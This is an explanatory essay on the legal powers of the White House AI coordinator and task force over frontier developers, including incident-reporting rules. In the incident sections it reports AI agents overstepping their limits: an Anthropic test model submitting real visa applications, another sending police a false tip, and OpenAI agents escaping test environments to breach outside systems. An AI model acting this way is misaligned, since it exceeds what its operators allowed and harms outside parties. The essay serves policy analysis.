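# Can a White House AI coordinator without statutory power steer frontier developers?

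## The White House AI coordinator: what the post is and who has held it

Jay Clayton, whom the press calls the "AI czar", chairs the White House task force on artificial intelligence. On 3 December 2026, task force members met the six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump in September, and the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Congress has not given Clayton the power to punish a company that misses the deadline.

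Presidents of both parties have created posts like Clayton's for decades. When a problem such as drugs, energy or an epidemic falls to many departments, each with its own budget and habits, the president names a coordinator, a White House official whose job is to align their work on it. Newspapers call these officials "czars", a term that came into regular use for the men who ran parts of the war economy under Franklin Roosevelt. The term has no legal meaning, so people apply it loosely. In 2009, critics of Barack Obama circulated lists of some thirty czars, several of whom held ordinary, Senate-confirmed agency jobs.

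Congress creates agencies and gives them powers by statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, can demand documents from a company and take it to court. The Commerce Department can require a license before certain products leave the country. The heads of these agencies need the Senate's consent and answer to the congressional committees that control their funding. By contrast, the president alone hires and dismisses White House advisers, who seldom testify before Congress. An adviser can call cabinet secretaries to a meeting, settle a dispute between them or take it to the president, and draft an order for the president to sign. All of this depends on other officials believing that the adviser speaks for the president.

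At the start of his second term, on 23 January 2025, President Trump signed an AI order that divided work between White House aides and agency heads. He told three aides, including the new Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, to review all agency actions taken under President Biden's AI order and identify any that stood in the way of the new policy. He then told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind those actions "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", according to the text in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* section on AI. The agency heads had to make these changes because the powers belonged to their agencies.

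Nobody at OpenAI or Google works for the president, and Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates the use or development of AI, as NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) noted on the day of the appointment. A coordinator who wants something from a frontier developer, one of the few companies that build the most capable models, therefore has to persuade either the company or an agency with the legal power to pressure it. Steering a developer means getting it to do something for safety that it would not have done anyway.

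The last part of that definition is the hardest to check. Suppose a company hires an auditor in December 2026. If its board had already picked the firm in the autumn, the task force's date did not steer the company, although the announcement would look the same. Companies have other reasons to spend money on safety, such as customers, state laws and the fear of an accident. A company negotiating a voluntary promise also has a strong incentive to offer what it already plans to do, so a signature is weak evidence of steering. Stronger evidence would be a company taking a step that it had resisted or that delayed a product, or signatories doing something that comparable companies outside the accord did not.

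### Who has held the post

The title, the office and the legal footing of the AI coordinator have changed almost every time the person has.

| When | Who | Formal post | What the role rested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| From January 2021 | Lynne Parker, then successors | Director of the National AI Initiative Office, in the White House science office | Act of Congress |
| October 2023 to January 2025 | Bruce Reed | Deputy chief of staff for policy; chair of the White House AI Council | Executive order |
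| 2023 to January 2025 | Ben Buchanan | Special adviser on AI | President's appointment |
| January 2025 to spring 2026 | David Sacks | Special Advisor for AI and Crypto | President's appointment; tasks from an executive order |
| About eight months of 2026 | Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff | Informal |
| From October 2026 | Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence; chair of the task force | President's announcement and a charter |

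Only the National AI Initiative Office was created by statute. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defense act, Congress told the president's science office to set up a small unit for AI. The unit supports the committees through which agencies coordinate their AI research, and it serves as a point of contact for universities and industry. Congress gave it no authority over companies, so having a statute does not by itself let a coordinator give orders to developers. The Act is due for renewal. In January 2026 a House subcommittee took testimony from Michael Kratsios, the head of the science office, to help prepare a reauthorization, according to the hearing charter for the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026).

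Biden ran AI policy through his own staff. His executive order of 30 October 2023 created a White House AI Council chaired by Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy. Ben Buchanan, a scholar of AI and national security, served as special adviser. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the council's legal basis.

Trump picked David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, as "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024. Trump's January 2025 order gave Sacks and two other presidential assistants 180 days to write an action plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump wanted to clear away Biden-era policies that he regarded as barriers to innovation, and nobody had asked Sacks to push frontier developers toward safety, so his tenure is poor evidence on whether a coordinator can do so. He stepped down in spring 2026 and became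 co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. By September, NPR reported, he was backing the idea of a slowdown in AI development that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had raised, while telling the industry's leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". If he is right, a developer that wants to be careful does not need a coordinator, and the harder cases are developers that do not want to be careful or that fear their rivals will not follow.

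Accounts differ on who ran AI policy after Sacks. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Susie Wiles, by then the former chief of staff, as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months, who orchestrated the departments and agencies. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), published on 18 June, in the middle of that period, said that Wiles had not typically been involved in day-to-day AI policy. It described influence as spread among five people: Wiles, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who carried on Sacks's agenda. Both accounts may be accurate. A chief of staff can decide which secretary handles a dispute without working on the substance, and Axios credited Wiles with helping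 to reopen talks with Anthropic after Bessent raised concerns about what its Mythos model could do to the financial sector. Her role may also have grown over the summer.

According to the Axios account, when nobody clearly held the job, Cairncross thought that the Treasury had become too involved in AI, and Bessent and his allies thought that Cairncross lacked urgency. The most forceful act toward a developer in those months came from Lutnick, who held no coordinating post but used his own department's powers to impose export controls on Anthropic in June.

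The search for a successor to Sacks went slowly. Gold (2026) reported in late September, in *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting*, that the president's plans for an "AI Force" and a czar had gone more than a week without a concrete step. Bessent had been the favorite until Trump said Bessent did not want the job, and others had suggested Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service. Trump named Clayton on 4 October, five days after Gold's report.

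Clayton had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and had been the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan before the Senate confirmed him as director of national intelligence in 2026. In a September interview with CNBC, he called super intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI, a "national security issue" and rejected calls for a pause, arguing that other countries would carry on. He kept his intelligence post when he took on AI, which makes him an unusual coordinator because he leads a body with its own legal powers. However, those powers concern the intelligence agencies, and the Senate confirmed him only for that job, so he has no more legal power over AI companies than Sacks had.

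### The task force and its charter

Trump announced that the group, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, would "coordinate the Federal Government's engagement" with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Its four leaders are Clayton, Kupor, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) also lists the vice president, the defense secretary, the Treasury secretary and Sacks as members. The group was to report to Trump and Wiles, the Associated Press wrote in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), but Wiles has since left.

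All four leaders bring an agency with them. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies, and Michael's office works for the largest customer in the federal government, whereas Kupor's has little to do with AI developers except as a source of government staff. The main structural difference from the Sacks years is that Clayton already has some agencies involved, while Sacks had to find one willing to act. Clayton still cannot order the FTC to open a case.

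The work has begun to divide along the same lines. Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the September accord, while Michael is to build a system through which developers give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The first incident the task force handled involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. In response, its four leaders warned all AI companies that delayed notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they named no penalty. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting, according to the White House.

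At that meeting, on Thursday 15 October 2026, the members adopted the charter. News reports had described a 120-day deadline since the task force became public, but its starting point was unclear. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) clarified that the 120 days began when the charter was adopted, so the task force's report is due on 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement on 4 October would have given 1 February.

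The report must set out the risks and opportunities of AI and determine the federal government's responsibilities. For this work, the task force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a separate study of risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (technology with both civilian and military uses), and "model control and accountability". Sacks co-chairs that council and sits on the task force, so the previous coordinator will help produce evidence that his successor relies on. The timing is also odd, because the last dates that the companies accepted on 3 December fall on 31 January 2027, twelve days before the government is due to define its own role.

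The task force's influence depends on how hard it intends to push AI companies, as well as on its power to do so. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that it would assess the risks and opportunities of AI while preventing overregulation that stifles innovation, as AFP reported in Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). In an interview excerpted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026), he said the president had asked that the country "stay the leaders in superintelligence" and that the interests of the American people come first. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, found that Clayton was getting mostly positive reviews in Washington two weeks into the job, and that the task force was concentrating on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*,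 described its mandate as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". If the companies end up doing little that is new, the cause could be a lack of legal power, a president who wants them left alone, or a cabinet that cannot agree on what to ask for.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, is hopeful about the arrangement. He expects Clayton to implicitly approve the six signatories of the accord forming a self-regulatory organization, a body through which an industry writes and polices its own rules. The task force would offer voluntary guidance and judge whether executive or legislative backstops are needed. Clayton is familiar with this model because, as SEC chairman, he oversaw the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices stockbrokers. But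 Nguyen argues that the arrangement could fail because nobody will trust six companies that define safety, choose the measurements and judge their own results, so he wants security agencies, civil society groups and allied governments to have a say in the standards.

The stockbrokers' regulator is a weaker precedent than it looks because it relies on federal law. Most brokers are legally required to join it, and the SEC generally has to approve its rule changes and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. Clayton had that legal authority when he oversaw self-regulation. Nguyen's backstops would have to come from Congress or from an agency that already has suitable powers. Until then, a developer can leave the self-regulatory body whenever membership becomes burdensome.

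### What scholars conclude about czars

Political scientists have studied these posts mainly through history and case studies, and they disagree about whom to count. In *Czars in the White House* (2015), Justin Vaughn and José Villalobos examine five sets of cases: the energy czar of the mid-1970s, the drug czar of the late 1980s, the AIDS czar of the 1990s, three national security czars whom George W. Bush appointed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Obama's czars for domestic policy. They argue that presidents assign a single problem to a trusted aide because the federal government has grown too complicated to manage through the departments alone and partisan polarization makes it hard to get anything through Congress. In their account, appointing czars had become an ordinary way to manage the executive branch, and the 2009 furor over Obama's appointees obscured this.

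This is about as favorable to czars as the academic literature gets, and the method limits what it can support. Five sets of prominent cases can show why presidents appoint czars and what the job involves. They cannot provide a success rate, because the sample leaves out obscure czars and no case shows what the agencies would have done without one. All five also concern the management of government, and whether a czar can influence private companies is at most a side question.

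Mitchel Sollenberger and Mark Rozell reach a much harsher verdict in *The President's Czars* (2012), a constitutional history of such appointments up to Obama. They define a czar narrowly, as an executive official whom the Senate has not confirmed but who makes final decisions, for example by controlling program budgets or issuing rules that bind officials or private parties. The Constitution requires the Senate's consent for senior officers so that Congress can check the people who wield public power. Czars in this sense wield that power without the Senate's consent, and Sollenberger and Rozell want Congress to stop tolerating the practice.

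By that definition, most AI coordinators have not been czars, since they made no final decisions. Sollenberger and Rozell's objection could still apply to them. If companies treated a date from the task force as binding because they feared what the FTC might do to those that missed it, the task force would in effect be making rules without notice or public comment. A company that disliked such a rule would have trouble finding anything to challenge in court. The more effectively a coordinator without statutory power steers companies, the more the objection applies.

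Paul Light, a scholar of government at New York University, thinks czars are too weak. In December 2008, as Obama was assembling his White House, Light told the Wall Street Journal that there had been many czars over the previous fifty years and that all of them had failed, citing homeland security and drug policy. He argued that presidents create czars because departments do not work properly or do not talk to each other, and that a new White House office rarely changes either fact. In his view, appointing a czar mostly just signals that an issue matters.

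Light gave this verdict in a newspaper interview without a count to back it, so it rests only on his long career studying federal management. "All" is also too strong. John Koskinen, who led the federal effort on the Year 2000 computer problem from 1998, had a small staff and little formal authority over industry. He worked largely by getting agencies and trade associations to share information, and the date change passed with few serious failures. His credit for that is disputed, because countries that spent far less on the problem also had little trouble. As with the auditor hired in December, it is hard to tell how much difference he made.

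The energy posts of 1973 are the closest comparison. That summer, Richard Nixon made John Love, a former governor of Colorado, his energy chief, with an office in the White House but no statutory powers. Love resigned after about five months, frustrated at how little he could do. William Simon replaced him in December, just after Congress had passed an act requiring the government to allocate oil and fuel. Nixon gave those powers to Simon's new office, so Simon could tell oil companies where to send their products. But the Arab oil embargo had begun in October, so Simon was also working during an emergency, which Love had not been for most of his time in the job. Comparing the two cases therefore can't separate the effect of the statute from that of the crisis.

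## What a coordinator can legally order

Nixon's two energy chiefs also had different legal standing. John Love was a presidential aide, while William Simon was deputy secretary of the Treasury, a post that requires Senate confirmation. Section 301 of title 3 of the U.S. Code lets a president delegate powers that Congress has given the president, but only to agency heads and officials whose jobs require that confirmation. Nixon therefore had a clear legal route for putting Simon, but not Love, in command of oil supplies.

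Most White House aides hold their jobs under section 105 of title 3 of the U.S. Code. The section lets the president hire staff for the White House Office and set their pay without following the usual civil service rules. It caps the number of aides on the highest salaries and provides that staff "shall perform such official duties as the President may prescribe". It does not list those duties or mention anyone outside the government.

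A coordinator without statutory power has wide freedom to advise and to convene meetings, but an AI company's chief executive can decline to attend. A broader job description would not change this, because the president can delegate only powers the president has, and no law gives the president general authority over AI companies.

Like Simon and unlike Love, Clayton heads an agency and was confirmed by the Senate. But his office gives him no power over the safety practices of AI firms. The National Security Act, as amended in 2004, lets the director of national intelligence set priorities for the intelligence agencies, shape their joint budget and see what they collect. The office's closest legal link to AI companies is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which since 2008 has let the attorney general and the director jointly direct communications companies to help collect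 the messages of foreigners abroad. Google and Meta have long received such directives, but nobody can use one to tell Google how to test a model or when to report an accident.

Trump could give Clayton more authority without going to Congress by delegating some presidential powers to him, such as those under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defense. In October, however, Trump announced only a coordinating role for Clayton. Sacks, who never held a Senate-confirmed post, could not have received delegated presidential powers under section 301.

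### Limits on the president and on advisers

The Supreme Court set limits on the president's own power over private companies in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, with steelworkers about to strike, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Court ruled the seizure unlawful by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure.

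Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which judges a president's act by what Congress has done on the subject. The president is strongest when Congress has authorized the act and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Where Congress has been silent, Jackson wrote, there is a "zone of twilight" in which the answer depends on events. Truman did badly on this test because Congress had decided in 1947 against giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes.

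An order requiring every AI lab to report accidents, without a statute behind it, would fall in what Justice Jackson called the "zone of twilight," where the president's authority is uncertain, because Congress has neither required such reports nor ruled them out. Its defenders would cite national security, but Truman made that argument for seizing steel mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him.

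The Constitution also limits who may use the powers that Congress grants. Under the Appointments Clause, "Officers of the United States" need the Senate's consent, unless Congress lets the president, a court or a department head appoint lesser officers alone. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court described an officer as someone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Court applied that test and also required that the person hold a continuing position. It found that the Securities and Exchange Commission's in-house judges were officers because they ran trials, took testimony and ruled on evidence. Their appointments were invalid because the commission's staff had made them instead of the commission itself, which could have done so lawfully.

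The Appointments Clause doesn't cover an aide who only advises, however much influence the aide has with the president. It does apply once the aide's own decisions have legal effect. Suppose Trump had ordered in 2025 that no lab could release a model until Sacks signed a form. Even if a statute had let the president require that form, Sacks would have been exercising an officer's authority without holding an office.

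Clayton would face a narrower difficulty because he already holds a federal office. In *Weiss v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to give existing officers new duties without a second appointment, and it considered whether those duties had to be germane to the old ones. Licensing AI models is very different from supervising spy agencies, so if Trump gave Clayton that job, a company could argue that the Senate had never confirmed him for it.

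Advisers are also exempt from most of the laws that govern how agencies behave. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to publish proposed rules, take comments on them and defend the result in court. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), Massachusetts challenged the 1990 census because the Commerce Department's way of counting federal employees overseas had cost it a House seat. The Supreme Court held that the president is not an agency under the Act. The president, not the commerce secretary, took the last step by sending the totals to Congress, so the Court had no final agency action to review under the Act.

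*Meyer v. Bush* (1993), from the federal appeals court in Washington, is closer to Clayton's task force. Ronald Reagan had put Vice President George H. W. Bush in charge of a group of cabinet members and senior aides who reviewed regulations. Katherine Meyer asked for the group's records under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers agencies, and the court ruled against her. It considered how close the group was to the president, whether it had a structure of its own and how much authority the president had delegated to it. The members were powerful because of the departments they ran, but the court concluded that the group itself had no substantial independent authority.

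Anyone who requested the AI task force's papers or tried to challenge its date for hiring auditors would probably get the same answer. But the exemption holds only while the task force has no real authority of its own, and without that authority it cannot make a company obey.

### The cases against Elon Musk

Musk's months in the White House tested how far an adviser can go. According to the background in *State of New Mexico v. Musk* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia), Trump's order renamed a technology unit, the U.S. Digital Service, as the U.S. DOGE Service and created a temporary organization inside it that would close on 4 July 2026. The order described a fairly limited job of modernizing the government's technology. The White House told the court that Musk was an adviser with no formal authority to make decisions, but his opponents said he was ending contracts, dismissing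 staff and closing agencies.

A group of states led by New Mexico sued in February 2025, and Judge Tanya Chutkan denied them an emergency order that month. In her *State of New Mexico v. Musk* (2025) opinion of 27 May, she dismissed Trump from the case but let the claims against Musk and DOGE continue. The states dropped their suit on 15 December 2025, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *DOGE Musk Appointment/authority* page, but a parallel suit by nonprofits, including the Japanese American Citizens League, continued. In March 2026 Chutkan dismissed the nonprofits' broadest complaints, about firings and canceled grants in general, because they did not identify specific agency actions. She let them continue to argue that Musk, or whoever led DOGE, had wielded the power of a Senate-confirmed official, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Face Claims of Musk Power Overreach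 as Trump Adviser*.

Judge Theodore Chuang in Maryland had gone further a year earlier, in a suit by 26 current and former workers at the foreign aid agency USAID. He found that Musk had probably exercised enough authority to need Senate confirmation, as The Fiscal Times' *DOGE Dismantling of USAID Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2025) reports. Ten days after the ruling, an appeals court suspended his order while it considered the case. None of these rulings settles whether Musk needed confirmation.

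Chuang's order is still a useful guide for a coordinator. It barred DOGE from acting at USAID without permission from an official who had legal authority there. A coordinator who persuades the right agency head to make and sign the decision therefore faces little risk under the Appointments Clause. The Supreme Court gave advisers more room in June 2025, in a dispute over DOGE's records, when it wrote that whether a body counts as an agency under the Freedom of Information Act "cannot turn on the entity's ability to persuade".

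AI companies would find it harder than Musk's opponents did to bring such a case. The USAID workers could show they had lost jobs and systems, while a lab that hires an auditor because Clayton asked has legally made its own choice.

Threats can be unconstitutional even when they come from officials with no power to punish, at least where speech is involved. In the early 1960s a Rhode Island commission on youth morality could not fine or prosecute anyone, but it sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court ruled that this was unconstitutional censorship. A lab might rely on the case if a coordinator threatened it over its model's outputs, and perhaps over what the lab itself had to publish.

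Winning a lawsuit over this kind of pressure would be difficult. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), states and social media users complained that White House staff and other officials had pressed platforms to take down posts. The Court threw the case out because the plaintiffs could not show that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals. Anyone trying to tell whether the task force has steered a lab has the same difficulty separating government pressure from the lab's own decisions.

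### What an executive order adds

An executive order binds the people who work for the president. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed one telling agencies to say "super intelligence" and to stop acknowledging the term "artificial intelligence", according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Federal officials have to comply, but Google can still describe its products in its own terms. When Trump wanted early access to new models in June 2026, he could only ask companies for it, and he cut the voluntary review from 90 days to 30, as Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports.

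Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 on a national policy framework for AI shows how much an influential coordinator can achieve through one. Trump wanted to stop states from writing their own AI rules. Sacks championed the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*, but it assigned nearly all the work to others. Trump told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their laws. The Commerce Department had to identify burdensome state laws, and agencies had to consider whether they could withhold discretionary grants from states that passed them. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, and the FTC had to explain how its ban on deceptive practices applied to them.

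Trump told these agencies to consult Sacks. He gave Sacks only one substantial job directly, which was to draft, with Michael Kratsios, a recommendation for a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. So Sacks could influence which state laws the Justice Department challenged and could propose a bill, but he could not sue California or set grant terms.

The agencies' own legal position was uncertain. The law firm Steptoe observed that the order relied on administrative pressure, investigations and lawsuits rather than on a federal statute, which overrides conflicting state law. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the original proposal had been a moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress declined to pass because senators of both parties opposed it. In Jackson's terms, a president who tried to impose the moratorium alone would be acting against the apparent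 will of Congress. Michigan Public (2025) warned in its headline about the signing that the order might not be legal. IAPP added that nobody knew exactly what criteria Commerce would use to choose which state laws to put forward for a lawsuit.

### The October 2026 incident directive

The task force issued its first instruction to the industry on 9 October 2026, five days after Trump named its leaders. Anthropic had been testing a model on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department processed none of them, and its officials said that nobody had breached its systems. Anthropic discovered the episode in late September and contacted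 the department on 8 October. Another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing.

Clayton and the three other leaders replied with a statement they gave to Axios. They told Anthropic to be open with the affected organizations and the public, and to help anyone it had harmed. They said every AI company must disclose incidents involving its models immediately, repair all the harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and put safeguards in place to keep the failure from recurring. They called this "not optional" and a national security obligation.

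The directive was legally optional. The four leaders cited no statute and did not define an incident, name an office to receive reports or set a penalty. The only instrument they mentioned was the memorandum of understanding with the leading labs, meaning the September accord. Stan reports that Trump has called it "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the signing but declined to sign, so they had not even made a promise. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) described the directive as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the firms.

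Writers on AI law and policy doubt that any existing federal law fills the gap. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) find no federal statute that clearly requires a company to report a breakout, in which an AI agent leaves its test environment and acts on outside systems. They cite OpenAI, which waited a month to tell Australia that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the notice to a general public inbox. The demand that companies repair all harm is also hard to base on existing law, because the main federal hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without authorization. That is difficult to show when a model acted alone. In November, Thallam argued in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (2026) that Congress could plausibly create a reporting regime.

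The administration had also taken nearly the opposite position ten months earlier, when Trump ordered Commerce in December 2025 to identify state laws that might force AI developers to report information in ways that violate the First Amendment. If a state legislature's reporting requirement can raise that concern, so can a demand from four officials without legislative authorization.

The directive is weak evidence of steering so far, because Anthropic had reported the visa applications before the leaders wrote it. But it did prompt officials to act. A week later, the day after Emil Michael took on the reporting system, the National Security Agency, the Commerce Department's standards institute (NIST) and the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency (CISA) published practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming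 a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes these practices.

The practices, which are voluntary, supply the definitions that the directive lacked. A "control incident" is one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. The visa applications seem to fit this definition. It excludes cases in which a model misbehaves mainly because an outsider tricked it, although Michael's reporting system is to cover them. The agencies also ask companies to record near-misses, preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected and find the root cause before restarting a system.

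By its 12 November meeting, the task force seems to have shifted its emphasis from warnings to incentives. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, says that members discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report attacks carried out with AI. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent, reports more specifically that officials urged agencies to limit, for 12 months, the regulatory liability of AI companies that report incidents. The page gives inconsistent dates for the meeting, and the two accounts differ on who would report, so this detail should be treated with caution.

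If Emergent is right, the offer has the same weakness as the warning. Clayton can ask agencies to be lenient with a company that reports, but he cannot grant it immunity, and no state attorney general or injured plaintiff has to honor his request. Legal protection matters because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report shows a prosecutor what a company knew and when. Congress has provided such protection for sharing data on cyber threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies a defense against lawsuits if they share the data in the approved way, but the law was close to expiring when the task force met.

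### One demand by five routes

Suppose the government wants frontier developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. The effect of that instruction depends greatly on who writes it and under what authority.

| Form of the demand | Whom it binds | What a firm that refuses faces |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's letter | Nobody | No legal penalty; bad publicity, and perhaps interest from an agency |
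| Executive order | Federal officials, and firms only where a statute backs the order | Nothing enforceable, or the penalties in that statute |
| Contract clause | Firms that accept the contract | Losing the contract, and possibly later federal work |
| Agency rule | Every firm within the agency's statute | Fines, subpoenas or court orders, as the statute allows |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers covered by the state law | For large developers, a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

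A company can ignore Clayton's letter, but knowingly making a materially false statement to the federal government is a crime, even when the government had no right to demand an answer. A company that doesn't reply therefore runs less legal risk than one that replies and conceals something, which is an awkward incentive for a reporting scheme.

A letter's legal force depends more on who sends it than on how it is worded. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, he probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security. Under that law, Commerce can privately tell a single company that it needs a license for a particular activity, and willfully ignoring the notice can be a crime.

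If Trump himself imposed the 15-day requirement by executive order and cited no statute, a lab could refuse and rely on *Youngstown* if the government sued. If he cited a statute that fits, a lab that refused would face that law's penalties. Biden's October 2023 order used the Defense Production Act this way to require some reports from developers. Under that act, willfully refusing to supply required information could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is small for a frontier developer, but the prison term might worry its executives.

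For years the Pentagon has required many of its contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and it could write a similar clause for AI models. A company that wants the work would have to accept the clause. If it then hid an incident and kept billing the government, it would risk a fraud suit for triple damages. The clause would not apply to companies with no federal contracts.

A developer that refuses contract terms can lose far more than the contract. In early 2026, Anthropic would not give up limits on how the military could use its models. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations describes a government-wide ban on Anthropic's tools, followed by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon had not said at that point which law it was using. The episode shows how much pressure officials can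 apply through contracts, but it gives no reason to expect that they will use that pressure for safety, since the administration was pressing Anthropic to relax its restrictions.

An agency rule can bind a whole industry, but the agency needs a statute that covers the subject, and it usually has to publish a draft and answer comments. In 2018 the SEC, then chaired by Clayton, issued guidance on how public companies should disclose cyber risks. In 2023, under his successor, it adopted a rule that gives companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident once they judge it material. The SEC can investigate and fine companies that don't comply.

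That rule concerns harm to the company's own systems and data, so it probably would not have covered a model that filed visa forms on someone else's website. Writing a new rule takes time. In 2022 Congress told CISA to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, and the agency took two years to publish even a draft.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, already requires developers to report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start in 2027 and allow 72 hours. Of the five routes, only these state laws give American frontier developers a general duty to report, now or in the near future. But SB 53 mainly covers incidents that cause death or injury, or that point to a catastrophe, and Fischer and Presta conclude that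 no breakout so far has clearly qualified. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California officials said the incident fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws also don't require an investigation or specify what evidence a company must keep.

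The European Union's AI Act reached further in the same case. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. The office found the notice inadequate and opened an investigation. Whether the Act required the notice is disputed, because nobody died and the breach did not disrupt critical infrastructure. Even so, OpenAI chose to file with a regulator that can impose fines and could then ask for more information.

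The visa applications would face different reporting requirements under each text. Anthropic found them in late September and contacted the State Department on 8 October, probably within 15 days of discovery, although the first application was five months old by then. SB 53 probably would not have required a report. Anthropic was arguably late by the task force's standard of immediate disclosure, and it faced no penalty.

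California's SB 53 could also give federal guidance some legal force. It lets the state's emergency services office accept a federal guidance document in place of the state's own reporting requirements if the document is at least as strict. A developer that declares it will follow the federal document then breaks state law if it doesn't. The practices that NIST and its partners published in October could become enforceable this way if California judged them strict enough. However, Trump's December 2025 order told the Justice Department to challenge this kind of state law.

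## Acting through agencies that hold legal powers

A coordinator who wants more influence than a letter can provide has to act through an agency that holds legal powers. The agency still signs the rule or sends the subpoena, its lawyers defend the decision in court, and it can refuse to use its powers for the coordinator.

### How borrowing works

The coordinator would first need to find an agency whose statute covers both the companies and the conduct. Often several agencies each have authority over only part of the conduct. In 2009, for example, one federal agency could limit a car's tailpipe emissions and another could set fuel economy standards, although burning less fuel is the main way to cut a car's carbon dioxide emissions.

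To use an agency's legal powers, the coordinator needs the head of that agency to agree. Only the president can overrule a head who refuses, and presidents have little time for such disputes. Freeman and Rossi (2012) surveyed how federal agencies work together and found that the most common tool may be the memorandum of understanding, which courts generally will not enforce. An agency that objects to a memorandum can make it fail by not cooperating.

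Freeman and Rossi use the example of permits for power lines across federal land. In 2005 Congress, frustrated by delays, told the Energy Department to coordinate the permits. Nine agencies signed a memorandum in 2006, but applicants still had to go through one agency after another. In 2009 nine agencies negotiated a new agreement with a White House office taking part, and they accepted deadlines and a single shared record. Freeman and Rossi conclude that such agreements may need a central coordinator to succeed. Their conclusion rests largely on one case, and a better agreement does not necessarily lead to faster permits.

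An agency's power is often most useful to a coordinator while the agency is writing a rule, because companies facing the rule then have a reason to negotiate. Once the rule is final, their main choices are to comply or sue. If the agency has not started writing one, they may assume it never will.

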